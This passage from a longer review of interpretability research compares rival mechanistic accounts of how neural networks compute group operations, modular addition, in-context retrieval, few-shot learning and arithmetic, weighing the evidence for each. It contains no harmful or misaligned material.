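Stander and colleagues also altered the trained networks to test the coset circuit's properties, and all the results matched their predictions. Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. (Wilson Wu is neither of the Wus cited earlier.) Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so a coset circuit is impossible.

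| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two input tables | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.7% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.9% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect on both groups. Exchanging the inputs should break any algorithm for S₅, because the order of multiplication matters. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss for both groups, which Wu and colleagues explain without mentioning cosets. ReLU(*x*) equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and the *x* parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Using |*x*| alone roughly doubles the remaining signal, which makes an already accurate network more confident.

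So these interventions did not discriminate between the coset account and the matrix algorithm. They could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supports it only weakly. The networks modulo 53 also don't show what the matrix algorithm would predict for S₅. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLUs multiply 1 × 1 matrices but not larger ones, so their account makes no definite prediction for most of these interventions.

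### A circuit with both properties

Wu and colleagues found structure that makes the accounts compatible. They call a set of vectors a ρ-set if the matrices of the representation ρ only rearrange its members. When ρ is the standard representation, the corners of a triangle form a ρ-set for S₃, and five evenly spaced points in four dimensions form one for S₅.

Let **p**₁, **p**₂ and **p**₃ be the triangle's corners and **u** a fixed direction. The circuit has a neuron for every pair of corners, and the logit for *c* is

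−Σ*_ij_* [**p***_j_* · ρ(*c*)**p***_i_*] × ReLU[**p***_j_* · ρ(*a*)**u** − **u** · ρ(*b*)**p***_i_*].

The terms inside the ReLU are the coset neuron's two inputs. The value of a position is how far its corner lies along **u**, and with a suitable **u** the three values are in the proportion 1, 0, −1 used above. The first bracket is the output weight. With corners at distance 1 from the center, it equals 1 if *c* sends card *i* to *j* and −½ otherwise, so the minus sign makes the neuron count against permutations that send *i* to *j*. The coset test therefore uses matrix entries, but no neuron has to multiply two matrices.

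Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they satisfy both earlier observations, that they use a single irreducible representation and that their values are constant on cosets. Coset tests would work with many sets of values, some of which would leave the right answer barely ahead. Wu and colleagues add that all the neurons in a circuit share the same **u**, so the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one is the same for every pair of inputs. In the three-card example, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong one 0.5 for all 36 pairs.

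The new account also explains why networks learn one of S₅'s two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common one and ten for the other, so complete circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues report that, across all the representations, the smaller the smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learn the representation. The account fits one case less well. Some of Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned a five-dimensional representation whose complete circuit would need 144 neurons, more than the 128 in the S₅ network they analyzed. These circuits may be incomplete.

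### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues scored the explanations with a method that Jason Gross and others had introduced earlier in 2024. They turned each explanation into a program, called the verifier, that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. A record of the verifier's run is therefore a mathematical proof of the bound, and a faster verifier gives a shorter proof.

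A good explanation of a network should let a verifier prove a lower bound close to the network's true accuracy in less time than testing every input takes. Without an explanation, a verifier can either run the network on every input to get its exact accuracy, which is slow, or always return a bound of zero, which is true of any network but useless.

The verifier for ρ-sets receives a description that assigns each neuron a representation and a pair of vectors. It then works in four steps:

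1. Build an idealized network that follows the description exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealized network.
3. For each input pair, calculate a limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones in favor of a wrong answer.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

For example, if the idealized margin is 10 and the difference is at most 7, the real network must be right. If the bound on the difference is 12 instead, the network may still be right, but the verifier can't count that input as correct.

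The explanation saves time in step 2. Since the idealized margin is the same for all inputs, the verifier can find it by running the idealized network once. Step 3 uses a quick inequality instead of computing all the logits. For a group of size *n* and a network with *m* neurons, brute force takes on the order of *mn*³ operations and the verifier *mn*². On S₅, where *n* = 120, brute force took 2.20 seconds and the verifier 0.75 seconds. The saving is much smaller than a factor of *n* because the verifier does more work per step.

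Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account on inspection | 91.7% |
| Cosets | 0% |

The ρ-set verifier guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that in many of these networks, contrary to the account, either **u** varied from neuron to neuron or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Networks with a varying **u** also tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution.

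For the coset account, the verifier averaged each neuron's weights over the cosets and used the worst case for everything the account does not specify. The idealized networks favored the right answer, but the upper bound on how much they differed from the real networks was much larger than the margin, so the lower bound on accuracy was zero. Because Stander and colleagues had not mentioned the bias, a constant that the network adds to each logit, Wu and colleagues also trained networks without one, but the accuracy bound was still zero. They did not build a verifier for the matrix algorithm.

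### How much the proofs decide

The 45 good bounds are strong evidence for the ρ-set account of those networks, because they cover every input and a badly wrong description of the weights would have produced a large difference in step 3. In the networks that fit on inspection, replacing all the weights with the idealized ones also lowered the loss, so the parts the account leaves out seem to be noise.

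The zero bounds for cosets are much weaker evidence. The networks are about 100 percent accurate, so a bound of zero means only that this verifier failed to prove that accuracy, and a better verifier may exist. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong, and that translating an informal explanation into a proof is an informal process. They do not treat a poor bound as strong evidence against an explanation.

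The same team wrote both verifiers and had more reason to perfect the one for its own explanation. Its automated search for ρ-sets was fragile, so the team ran it several times on each network and kept the description that gave the best bound. For cosets, the team used a fixed rule that picked the largest subgroup leaving less than 1 percent of the variance within cosets. Keeping the best description can't make a guarantee false, but it makes the comparison less even. The 0.75 seconds also excludes the time spent finding the description. A fairer comparison would let the proponents of each explanation write its verifier, with the same limit on running time.

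Even then, the score might not show which explanation is better. One could give a faster proof and the other a tighter bound, and there is no rule for how much accuracy justifies an extra second of running time. The result also depends on what the verifier has to prove. When Wu and colleagues tried to bound the loss instead of the accuracy, none of their methods gave a useful bound.

No explanation has given a strong bound for the other 55 networks. About ten of these fit the ρ-set account on inspection but still got a weaker guarantee. The account applied less often to some other groups, failing inspection in 48 percent of networks for S₄ and 78 percent for A₅, the even permutations in S₅. Both earlier observations about single neurons held in every network that Wu and colleagues examined. The earlier descriptions therefore apply more widely, although the ρ-set account is more complete where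 it holds.

A later theorem supports part of this account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron toward a single irreducible representation, with weights of the form **p** · ρ(*a*)**u**. The proof assumes neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and an idealized training process on all possible products. For non-commutative groups, the theorem describes individual neurons and does not establish that they share a direction **u** or form complete ρ-sets. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the variation in learned representations between random seeds as still an open problem.

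Later researchers have drawn different conclusions from the dispute. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the coset result as refuting the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal, and they do not cite Wu and colleagues. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) instead extends the matrix account to multiplication modulo composite numbers, where some elements have no inverse.

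### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division, so on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solves this task with trigonometry, and Chughtai and colleagues generalized that method in their matrix algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found networks that seemed to do modular addition differently.

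Both algorithms place each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*n*, *n* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, for example in

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which usually lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to determine which line, or pizza slice, contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which ReLUs can compute as |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

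The algorithms give these logits for an answer *c*:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The additional factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the center. On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, the sums 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the center, so every logit for 1 + 7 is 0. Networks can reduce this problem by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

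Zhong and colleagues studied addition modulo 59 and developed two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each input's embedding. If the logit depends only on the midpoint of the two embeddings, the responses are identical and the score is 1. Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means the logit depends mostly on the difference, as in the pizza formula.

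| Measurement | Typical of pizza | Typical of clock | Network with constant attention | Network with trained attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Close to 1 | Lower | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also intervened on the embeddings, keeping one circle at a time. Accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs in the constant-attention network, but did not depend on the difference in the trained-attention network. This intervention distinguishes the two proposed algorithms, and each network behaved as expected under the one proposed for it. On the isolated circles of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula 75 percent.

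The clock account also left one result unexplained. After Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle in the trained-attention network, its logits for the right answer varied with the sum *a* + *b*, which neither formula predicts. They conjecture that the network's final step is imperfect when it has only one circle.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers that mixed constant and trained attention in different proportions. Networks with little trained attention mostly had pizza-like scores, and those with more had clock-like scores, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more trained attention to reach clock-like scores. Some networks near the boundary may use a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

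The clock and pizza explanations apply to a minority of these networks. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. The other networks used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Do clocks and pizzas share one structure?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The numbers that share a given remainder form a coset, and the answer is the only number in the cosets for both remainders.

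A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones. They reorder the numbers around a circle by taking steps of a fixed size, and an approximate coset is a run of neighbors in the new order. A neuron whose input follows a sine wave is active only on such a run. Neurons with different frequencies correspond to different step sizes, and together they identify the answer.

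They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 59, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 95 percent chance that the correct answer's logit, which is 6, exceeds every other logit by more than 0.6. In trained clock, pizza and simpler networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn frequencies that matched those cosets.

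This account unifies the two algorithms by leaving out the step where they differ. McCracken and colleagues describe clocks and pizzas as different ways of carrying out one template. The template therefore can't identify which one a network uses, but it is still useful for predicting how many frequencies the network will learn.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice, and that networks with trained attention have the pizza structure too. They assume that the input to each neuron in the first layer after attention has the form

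cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′),

where the phases φ and φ′ shift the two waves. They then prove that if the phases are always equal, the inputs to all neurons with that frequency trace out a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, they trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

The theorem can't rule out the clock by itself, because it assumes a form that adds a function of *a* to a function of *b*, whereas the clock algorithm needs their product. The case against the clock therefore rests on measurements of trained networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. In both, two dimensions captured over 99 percent of the variance in the neurons' inputs, as they would for the clock's circle, but the points filled a disc. Counting holes in the data, which distinguishes a disc from a circle, also mostly indicated discs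 in the first layer across 100 random seeds for each design.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then compared where neurons were most active in hundreds of trained networks. The distributions for constant and trained attention were 0.02 apart on a standard measure of distance, and each was 0.10 to 0.12 from the distribution for networks that simply add the two embeddings. All these differences were statistically significant, so the networks with constant and trained attention are very similar in this respect but not identical.

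A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, had a torus rather than a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family of structures because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. But the projection loses information because it sends every pair of opposite points to the center of the disc. The pizza algorithm fails on those pairs, while a network with a torus does not. Predicting a network's errors would therefore still require knowing which structure it has.

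The shared disc also does not yet explain the earlier measurements. Wu and colleagues quote an identity from other work on modular addition. If the neurons have equal phases φ = φ′ spread evenly around the circle, and matching output weights, the ReLUs produce logits proportional to the pizza formula. The right answer's logit would then depend only on *a* − *b*, and distance irrelevance would be close to 0, but Zhong and colleagues measured 0.85 in the published clock network.

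Uneven phases or small departures from the assumed form could account for the gap, or the attention layer could be doing some of the multiplication after all. To find out, one could replace each neuron's input in that network with its best-fitting disc version and measure distance irrelevance again. McCracken and colleagues made such replacements but judged them by accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a clock from a pizza when both solve the task.

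## Disputes over circuits in trained language models

Researchers could check an explanation of the arithmetic networks on every possible input, but they can't do this for a language model, which may also have several ways to do the same task. Researchers have proposed rival accounts of how language models look up facts stated in the prompt, learn from examples in the prompt, and add two numbers.

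### Retrieval by position, word or pointer

When a prompt lists which object is in which box, a language model must bind each object to its box to answer questions later. Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that the model tags both members of a pair with the same label. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recounts that later researchers linked this label to the pair's place in the list, as in the position hypothesis from the cup thought experiment.

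This positional account worked well for lists of two or three groups but predicted behavior poorly for lists of seven. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore tested lists of up to 20 groups and compared three mechanisms, which differ in what the model carries forward from the question:

- **Positional:** the place of the right group in the list.
- **Lexical:** the entity named in the question, which the model then looks up in the list.
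- **Reflexive:** a pointer to the answer, which the model follows back to the answer's place in the list.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the answer comes before the entity mentioned in the question. In "Tim loves tea", the model can't store information about tea at the word "Tim", because "tea" comes later. But it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea" and use that pointer when someone asks who loves tea.

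Ordinary prompts cannot separate these mechanisms either, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bottle in box C | Bottle in box Q |
| Second | Pen in box A | Ball in box A |
| Third | Ball in box Q | Pen in box C |
| Fourth | Rock in box N | Rock in box N |
| Question | Where is the rock? | Where is the pen? |

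The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original prompt. The positional mechanism now points to the third group, so it predicts Q. The lexical mechanism uses the pen to find the answer and predicts A, while the reflexive mechanism follows the pointer to C. If the patch has no effect, the answer stays N. Because the patch replaced the whole residual stream at that token, the researchers did not have to learn a mapping that might have favored one hypothesis.

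The experiment covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Position largely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle of a 20-group list, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the smallest Gemma model's answers. Many other answers came from groups close to the one that position indicated, so position still seemed to give the model an approximate location.

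The reflexive and lexical mechanisms had more influence in the middle of the list. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer was the first entity in a group, and the lexical mechanism when it was the last.

The patched activations could still have held the answer "C" itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that its answer did not appear in the original prompt. The model would then output that answer if the activations held the answer itself, but not if they held a pointer. When they patched the usual layer, the model did not give the absent answer. It did when they patched the next layer, after retrieval, so it was not just avoiding words missing from the prompt.

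### Does the combined model just have more freedom?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a model that adds the three signals together. If position points to group *i_P*, the lexical mechanism to *i_L* and the reflexive mechanism to *i_R*, the score for group *i* is

*w*_pos_ × *N*(*i*; *i_P*, σ²) + *w*_lex_[*i_L*] × 1{*i* = *i_L*} + *w*_ref_[*i_R*] × 1{*i* = *i_R*}.

The first term is a bell curve centered on the positional group, with a width σ that depends on *i_P*. Each of the other terms raises the score of a single group, since 1{ } equals 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise.

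With 20 groups, the combined model has 44 parameters: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and three numbers that set the width of the curve. The exact positional account, which puts all the probability on one group, has no parameters. So the combined model may fit better because it is more flexible.

The researchers averaged the answer probabilities over 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R*. They used 70 percent of the combinations for fitting and 15 percent for the final test. The scores below are for the smallest Gemma model on a task about musicians. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical.

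| Model | Parameters | First entity | Second entity | Third entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All groups equally likely | 0 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Approximate position (bell curve) | 4 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Approximate position and lexical | 24 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Approximate position and reflexive | 24 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All three | 44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

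Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasize that the combined model averages 0.95, against 0.44 for exact position. Exact position is a weak baseline, because it does worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The bell curve is a stronger version of the positional account, and the combined model beats it by 0.12 to 0.26.

Extra parameters don't explain this gain, because the researchers scored the models on combinations they had not used for fitting. The two 24-parameter models give a more direct check. When the question asks for the first entity, adding 20 reflexive weights raises the score from 0.69 to 0.94, while adding 20 lexical weights leaves it unchanged. For the third entity, the lexical weights help and the reflexive ones barely do. We'd expect this pattern from a language model that processes text from left to right.

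The test held out combinations of three positions, but each position had appeared separately in the training data. The researchers also fitted new parameters for each task and type of question, so the score does not show that one set of parameters works for all of them.

Averages over 150 interventions could look mixed even if the model used only one mechanism on each prompt. However, when the lexical and positional groups were close together, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional one weaker, which suggests that the model combines the two signals on the same prompt.

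### The mixture in newer models

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching experiment on 22 models. Thirteen used rotary position embedding (RoPE), a standard way to encode token positions, in the same way throughout the network. The other nine were hybrids that varied the encoding between layers or omitted it from some.

Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in every standard model, and either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common in every hybrid. Enouen and Galhotra also calculated the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined, which ranged from 0.59 to 1.85 in standard models and from 0.28 to 0.53 in hybrids. In the standard model with the lowest ratio, position was the most common mechanism but accounted for only 37 percent of the answers that the three mechanisms explain.

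These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three designs with 665 million parameters that other researchers had trained in the same way. The ratio was 0.30 for the standard design, 0.40 when half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens, and 0.14 when the remaining layers also had no position encoding. After further training on longer texts, the ratios were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13.

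Removing the encoding therefore seems to weaken positional retrieval, although each design was trained only once. The lexical mechanism was the most common in all three designs, even the standard one, because the boxes task that Enouen and Galhotra used strongly favors it.

The evidence favors a mixture of mechanisms over purely positional retrieval in long lists. The proportions depend on the model, the task and the place in the list. Other kinds of text may need a different account. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies passages that state several relations for each entity, such as where a product was made and who owns it. It proposes that the model organizes its activations like a grid, with a cell for each pair of entity and relation.

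### Induction heads and function vectors

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as several words paired with their opposites. Researchers call this few-shot learning, a form of in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated text, do more than copy and play a major role in in-context learning generally.

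A rival explanation involves function vectors, which are summaries of a task that researchers extract from the outputs of certain attention heads. Adding a function vector to the model's activations can make the model do the task without useful examples in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

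- **Induction score.** They repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much the head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time.
- **Function-vector score.** They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, which made the examples useless. They then replaced the head's output with its average on intact prompts for the same task and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

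Heads in the top 2 percent by induction score counted as induction heads, and those in the top 2 percent by function-vector score counted as function-vector heads. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical head in either group ranked above 90 to 95 percent of all heads on the score that defined the other group.

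This relationship makes a simple ablation hard to interpret. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but some of those heads also had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second ablation in which they spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2 percent of induction heads when removing function-vector heads.

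They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The method gives function-vector heads an advantage because their score measures how much they help the model answer few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt reduced the problem by using separate tasks for scoring and testing, but both sets of tasks required the same skill. Ranking induction heads by how much they help the model copy text would make the comparison fairer.

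Sparing the top 2 percent also doesn't completely separate the groups. In a model with 1,024 heads, it protects about 20, while the largest ablations removed about 205. Heads just below the cutoff on one score could still be removed for the other. This overlap should make the two ablations more alike, so it is unlikely to explain why their effects differed so much.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

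The earlier work on induction heads used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since a model that learns from context should predict later tokens better. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference. In the models they tested with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap shrank as models got larger.

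So each kind of head mattered more on one of the measures. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones. Their result therefore counts against induction heads as the main cause of few-shot learning in larger models, but induction heads may still be important for using a long context.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) supports this division. The study compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that used some layers more than once. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. But removing induction heads did increasing damage to next-token prediction over a context of 4,096 tokens, while the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly leveled off. In the grown and looped models,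 induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens.

### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints for each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise around when induction heads appeared and kept rising for the rest of training. The early gains came before function-vector heads formed, so induction heads may have produced some of those gains.

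Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, which then fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest two explanations:

- **Replacement.** Induction is an early, simpler version of the function-vector mechanism, and a head gives it up once the better mechanism develops.
- **Combination.** A function-vector head performs induction along with something else. Its induction score falls because its attention becomes more varied.

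The replacement explanation doesn't account for why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The combination explanation is hard to reconcile with the ablations, because removing function-vector heads that lacked high induction scores still hurt performance a lot. Yin and Steinhardt lean toward replacement but describe both as conjectures. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

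Induction heads and function-vector heads may not be entirely separate categories. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum in the examples is one too high. It identified heads that are connected much like induction heads, but instead of copying a token, each contributes a different part of the function "add one". A head can therefore find information like an induction head and use it like a function-vector head.

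For few-shot accuracy in larger models, the evidence favors function-vector heads. How they develop, and how much they depend on induction, is still open.

### Two accounts of addition

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, an even first number, or a result with 6 as its middle digit. Many of these neurons raise the logits of answers that fit the pattern. Each has a small effect, but many of them raise the logit of the right answer together.

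Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead propose a version of the clock algorithm found in small networks. They say that the model represents a number *a* by the value *a* itself and by its position on four circles:

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The circle with *T* = 10, for example, gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole nine-part representation a helix. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they describe four steps:

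1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices to the last token.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

The studies used two of the same models and two closely related ones, but their prompts were different:

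| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B |
| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Prompt | Only the problem | The problem after a short instruction or introduction |
| GPT-J's accuracy on addition | 23% | 80.5% |
| Pythia's accuracy on addition | 30% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy of the 8B Llama model | 97% | 98.0% |

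Both teams ran their main interventions on problems the model had answered correctly. GPT-J answered less than a quarter of the addition problems correctly in one study and about four-fifths in the other. The range of numbers also matters, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, and about two-thirds of the numbers from 0 to 300 have three digits. The two accounts of GPT-J could therefore both be right about different problems.

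### What each study tested

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B were enough for accurate arithmetic. For each operation, they matched 91 percent of these neurons to at least one heuristic. They then removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it did on problems that did not fit.

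In another test, they chose which neurons to remove for each problem by checking which heuristics the problem fit. In Pythia, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every training checkpoint they examined. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, then replaced the activations for that number with a helix fitted to the original one. They measured the increase in the original answer's logit and reported the highest value across layers:

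| Replacement | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| Actual activations | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the linear part | 6.83 |
| The activations' nine main dimensions | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix kept most of the information that GPT-J uses, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not. A helix for *a* + *b* also described the activations at the last token well. But any method of addition has to represent the sum somewhere, so this fit does not show that the model found the sum by trigonometry. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They found weaker evidence for the sum's helix in Llama3.1-8B. They suggest that this model may also use other algorithms, partly because of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues had found in Llama3-8B.

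Each team compared its account with simple baselines, not with the other account, and many of the results fit both. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 or 7 can be described as a heuristic or as a wave with a period of 5. Under either description, removing the neuron should reduce accuracy most on problems with those sums.

GPT-J's mistakes also fit both accounts. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7 percent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 percent were exactly 10 too high. The circle with *T* = 10 and heuristics for the last digit would both explain this, because neither can distinguish between numbers with the same last digit.

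### Experiments that could separate them

The accounts differ on whether later neurons rely on a shared representation of the sum. Under the trigonometric account, changing that representation should change the answer, even if information about the original numbers remains. If many neurons instead respond directly to the original numbers, their output should shift the answer back toward the original sum.

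*Arithmetic in the Wild* reports a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers studied addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model answered with the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60 percent of cases.

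The researchers also changed only the parts of the activations that encoded the sum as waves, which steered the model toward a different answer. This worked on problems about months, weekdays and hours, even though they had identified the waves using ordinary addition. The result supports the idea that these tasks share a representation of the sum. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times as large as usual, and they suggest that these features may not fully override the model's later computation. One reason could be that some neurons respond directly to the original numbers.

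The same study connects the two accounts at the level of neurons. It found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, that the model uses for all four tasks. They work in groups that each compute the sum for a wave with a particular period. Specialized neurons can therefore build the kind of representation that the trigonometric account describes, so choosing between heuristics and trigonometry is partly a choice between descriptions. Whether the neurons work as one procedure or as independent rules remains a substantive question.

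No published experiment appears to have scored both accounts on the same model and problems. One could replace each important neuron's activation with the value each account predicts, then compare the model's answers on problems not used for fitting. Both accounts would need similar flexibility in fitting the activations. Kantamneni and Tegmark made replacements of this kind in GPT-J and kept about 75 percent of the performance they got with the actual values. However, their formula has 27 adjustable parameters per neuron, enough that it could also fit some neurons that follow simple heuristics.

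Neurons that respond to remainders on division by 3, 7 or 11 would be especially informative. Nikankin and colleagues include these remainders in their list of heuristics, but none of these divisors matches any of the helix's four periods. If such neurons turned out to be important for addition, the helix would be an incomplete explanation.

Another possible explanation is that models use separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. Baeumel and colleagues found such circuits even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token, according to *Close enough?* (2026). *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compares candidate explanations for a related task, judging which of two quantities is larger. It favors heuristics but does not rule out exact computation, and it notes that one model could use both.

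The answer may also vary between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models from scratch on addition and found that several strategies work when each number is a single token. The representation a model learned depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training. A result for GPT-J therefore would not establish how Llama adds.

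## Rival sets of features for the same activations

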